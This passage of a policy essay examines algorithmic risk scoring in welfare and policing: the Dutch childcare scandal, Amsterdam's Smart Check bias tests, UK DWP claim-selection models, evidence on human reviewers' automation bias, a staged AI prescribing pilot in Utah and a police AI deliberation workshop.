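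The tax authority used a self-learning model to select applications for checks, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications got no explanation of the scores. Without one, they could hardly tell whether a high score was justified or the result of prejudice.

The model was only part of the problem. Investigators also targeted whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to the families who used them. The authority read the law as requiring parents to repay a full year's benefit if they could not prove that they had paid their own small share of the costs. The country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019, so parents who appealed lost, and officials could cite the rulings as proof that they were right. Palmen's advice became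 public only in 2020, after journalists, lawyers and two members of parliament had pursued the affair for years.

More contact with parents would not have been enough in either country, because many officials already knew what was happening. The people who listened to complaints could not change the method, and no rule required those who could change it to respond.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's officials wanted to avoid another such scandal, and in 2019 they began to develop Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators could demand bank statements and visit homes unannounced, yet they found nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigated. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of cases and save €2.4 million a year.

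The safeguards were extensive. The model used 15 facts, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model that let staff inspect its reasoning. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city assessed the effects on privacy and human rights and planned training against automation bias. One employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide.

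The city tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Staff re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results by nationality.

| First test | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
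| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The second row shows that the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse, since they were about 30% more likely to face a needless investigation. The third row suggests the opposite, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often wrong. Both are correct. The city decided to equalise the figures in the second row, because a needless investigation is what hurts people. It reweighted past cases in the training data until applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities were almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged.

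Smart Check then processed nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023, and the bias reversed. Dutch applicants were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that the main effect was that the city investigated more people, with little change in the chance of finding a real problem. A likely reason is that more than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of recipients. A higher threshold would have reduced flags but not necessarily removed the bias.

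openresearch.amsterdam, which published an overview of the project, is more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. One reason for the disagreement may be that, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

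### The council that said no

In autumn 2021, the city presented Smart Check to its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. The council concluded in March 2022 that the experiment affected "the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". Its members objected to age as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control. They also argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify searching everyone's data. The city removed age and some other variables but went ahead with the project.

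Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the system in November 2023 because he could not be sure that it did not discriminate. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

The risk-based safeguards did much of what they were meant to do. The tests detected a bias that no applicant could have seen from her own case, and an official acted on the results before the city extended the system. The Participation Council had predicted discrimination, though it could not have known that the bias would reverse. It had also asked, 20 months earlier, whether the city should be doing this at all, which bias testing could not settle. City council members could have answered that question, but they did not learn about the project until the month officials had set for the pilot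 to start.

Smart Check also shows how an audit can miss harms that nobody has listed. Lighthouse Reports found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged, and that the correction for nationality had widened one such gap. The city confirmed that it had not looked at whether applicants had children. TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) describes guidance on testing such systems, which the Dutch standards body published in June 2026. A longer checklist will help, although no checklist can cover every combination of characteristics.

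Stopping the model did not make the process fair, because the city went back to its caseworkers, who by its own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the old process discriminatory too. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on its caseworkers' biases. The Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city to stop, has asked why it does not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but have never applied. Looking for these people would be the kind of attentiveness that Tronto recommends, and the worst result of a wrong flag would probably be an unnecessary letter.

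### Choosing which British claims to review

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses Targeted Case Reviews to check whether people are getting the right amount of Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes. According to *Targeted Case Review*, a guide by the charity Welfare Benefits Unit, a review may find overpayment, underpayment or fraud. The DWP has reviewed more than a million cases and presents the programme as a way to stop people falling into debt.

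IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department is testing an AI model that selects claims for these reviews. The department says staff will make all the decisions. A month earlier, an opposition MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many referrals proved right, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". It listed the reviews among its measures against fraud and error but gave no rates. The reply may well be accurate, since a review is not a fraud investigation. But a review can uncover suspected fraud, and the reply would not help an MP judge whether the new model is fair.

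An older model, which screens requests for an advance on a first payment, is better documented. DWP's published record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes two good safeguards. Staff who review a request do not see its score or know that a model selected it, so they cannot defer to the model. They also receive a random sample of other requests, which lets the department compare the model with random selection. The model finds fraud about three times as often.

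The model's benefits are small. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the model saved less than £5 million over three years, through about 7,000 rejected requests. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone. The department's fairness analysis found that the model was more likely to refer foreign nationals than British nationals, although staff rejected the same share of referred requests from both groups.

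By Amsterdam's standard, that is unfair. Suppose the model refers 20 of every 1,000 British applicants and 40 of every 1,000 foreign ones, and staff reject half of the referred requests in each group. Referred requests are equally likely to be rejected in both groups, but 20 of every 1,000 foreign applicants face an unnecessary check, compared with 10 of every 1,000 British ones. The harm to each person is much smaller than in Robodebt, since the typical delay for people whose requests staff approve is one day. The department has promised to retrain the model. But it has too little data on other protected characteristics, such as race, to test fully for bias, and it withheld 17 fields from the published record because it said fraudsters might use them.

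Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* confirms that caseworkers get a mixture of high-scoring and low-scoring cases without seeing the scores. The campaign group concluded that the algorithm does not influence the outcome of a review. But it can influence who gets reviewed, and some claimants find the review itself harmful.

Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026) describes one of them, whom it calls Jane. Nothing suggests that an algorithm selected her claim. The department knew that she had a history of suicidal thoughts. A review that began in August 2024 led her to attempt suicide, and her doctor warned the department about the risk. The department began another review less than three months after that one ended, although it is supposed to wait at least six. It apologised after she complained, then restarted the review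 in March 2026. The latest began on 12 November. A complaints body found that staff had ignored her requests to speak to the department's welfare team. On the same day, the department promised to stop reviewing her.

Jane had plenty of contact with the department. By her account, when she phoned about the latest review, a helpline worker told her she was getting "free money" and asked what she was moaning about. A sympathetic worker would have been better, but software that blocked claimants from being selected again within six months would have protected her whoever answered the phone. A care-based arrangement sometimes needs a fixed rule so that later officials have to act on what earlier ones learned.

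The department also needs to hear from claimants who do not complain. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who had been through these reviews. It is the first empirical study of the programme, which began to expand in 2022. The department could commission such interviews before it extends the new model, though an outside body should conduct them. Debbie Abrahams, who chairs the parliamentary committee that scrutinises the department, has accused it of "failing to put the needs of vulnerable people first" (Markson, 2026, *Culture change at DWP too slow, committee chair warns*).

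### Do human reviewers catch mistakes?

Officials in Amsterdam and London both promised that a person would make every decision. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested how much protection that gives. They had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The least experienced gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

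Officials may be less trusting. In three Dutch experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), one of them with civil servants, people did not follow an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. Some child protection workers in Colorado looked for faults in a score only when they disagreed with it. A reviewer can therefore fail by deferring to the software or by ignoring it, and an organisation needs to check to know which is happening.

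Adding reviewers helps less than it seems to. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 applicants and three employees review them in turn. If each employee independently clears 80% of the applicants who reach them, an average of 0.8 applicants (100 × 0.2³) will still be under suspicion at the end. But if the first employee clears 80% and the other two simply trust that judgment, 20 will be. In Amsterdam's process, an applicant cleared only by the third employee would also have already been investigated.

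In 2022, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what such policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight can make a bad system look acceptable. He would require an agency to show that its form of oversight works before it uses the system. An agency could do this by adding deliberately wrong outputs to a trial and counting how many its reviewers catch. Airports test their security staff in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage.

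### Staged supervision in Utah

A pilot in Utah reduces human supervision in stages. Since 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported that month. It can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

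If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in 100 patients is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. A perfect record among the first 100 patients would therefore still be compatible with an error rate of almost 3%. After 500 patients without a serious error, the equivalent figure is about 0.6%. That is reasonable reassurance for a cream, but not for a drug that could kill one patient in 200.

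Later checks are weaker. If a doctor reviews 20 prescriptions a week and 1% of prescriptions are wrong, the doctor has only an 18% chance of seeing a mistake in a given week (1 − 0.99²⁰). The reviews may also miss problems that don't show up in a prescription, such as depression caused by acne that a patient was too embarrassed to mention. Somebody would have to call her a few weeks later and ask how she was.

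Staging works here because a doctor can recognise a wrong prescription quickly and the likely harm is small. The same schedule would have done little good in Robodebt if the reviewers had accepted income averaging. But limiting the first stage to 100 debts, then requiring reviewers to compare them with payslips, would have spared hundreds of thousands of people.

### Thirty people assess police AI

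Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council two years into the project. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, tried to involve people while a police force could still easily drop an idea. They held a one-day workshop in Britain with 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics. About half the participants came from ethnic minorities.

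The participants worked in six mixed groups to discuss 13 possible uses of AI, focusing particularly on racial bias. For each use, they read a short information sheet and then chose green (deploy with minimal checks), amber (deploy only in specific contexts with rigorous checks) or red (do not deploy). They also wrote down their reasons and conditions. In the afternoon, the organisers reshuffled the groups so that nobody worked with the same people again.

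They objected most to predicting who will reoffend, and all four groups that rated it chose red. Better data would not have changed their minds, because they doubted that such a prediction would prevent any crime. Some suggested asking instead what would help a person avoid reoffending, such as housing or a job. Within a few hours, these participants had reached an idea close to Asaro's proposal that designers start from the possible actions.

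Most groups accepted live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, but only for serious crimes and not for offences such as cannabis use. They wanted checks on who was on the watchlist as well as on the software's accuracy. They also accepted maps of likely crime locations, which researchers often criticise, but objected to relying on arrest data and to counting more arrests as success.

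Jorgensen and colleagues count three uses as rejected outright, which slightly overstates the opposition. Two of the five groups chose red for predicting who will become a victim of crime, and three chose red for advice on whether to continue an investigation. The other groups chose amber in each case. The study reports no ratings from before the discussions, so it cannot show whether anyone changed their mind. Participants did change the scope of the proposals, by replacing one purpose or attaching conditions to another.

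The workshop had no power to stop anything. The organisers recruited most community representatives through a police programme on race, and they acknowledge that people who refuse to work with the police at all were absent. One participant noted that young people were missing. Jorgensen and colleagues warn police forces not to cite the ratings as community approval, because every rating came with conditions.

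Participants also could not test the software. In March 2026, Essex Police paused live facial recognition after a study it had commissioned found significant differences in how the system performed for Black people. The workshop had asked for checks on bias, but finding out whether there was any took technical work.

### What should trigger a stop?

Audits can find patterns that the people affected cannot see. A woman in Amsterdam who faced a needless investigation could not have known that women faced more of them than men. Audits can also cover people who never complain. In June 2026 the inspector general of the US Social Security Administration published an audit of benefit sanctions, which the Empire Justice Center's *OIG Audit of Reviewed Administrative Sanction Cases* summarises. Auditors randomly sampled 225 people referred for a possible sanction and found errors in 168 cases, or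 75%. As with refusals by health insurers, appeals alone could not have shown this. But the referrals dated from 2017 to 2022, so some were nine years old by the time the audit was published.

People who live with a system's decisions can report a harm within days, including one that no auditor has thought to measure. They can also question the system's purpose, as the Participation Council and the police workshop did. The Jorgensen study cites earlier research on a crime-mapping application in which community members were more likely than experts to question its purpose. But frightened or exhausted people often stay silent, and the outcome of a complaint can depend on which official receives it. A formal right of appeal may not reassure people, since the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that such a right raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly.

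Each approach can make up for some of the other's weaknesses if a warning has consequences. For example, a legislature could require a benefit office to suspend a method once a tribunal has rejected it in, say, five cases, unless the office appeals. Under that rule, Australia would probably have had to publicly defend averaging in 2017, more than two years before it conceded. Complaints could also determine what auditors examine next. If several parents reported that Smart Check kept flagging families, the next bias test would have to include people with children.

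Giving a panel of recipients a veto is harder to justify. Recipients know best what an investigation is like, but other residents pay for the benefits, and a veto in Amsterdam would have left the biased caseworkers in place. A better rule would let the panel force a public vote by elected representatives before a system is used on real applications. The representatives would see the panel's objections and the test results before voting, and a council that went ahead anyway would have to explain why.
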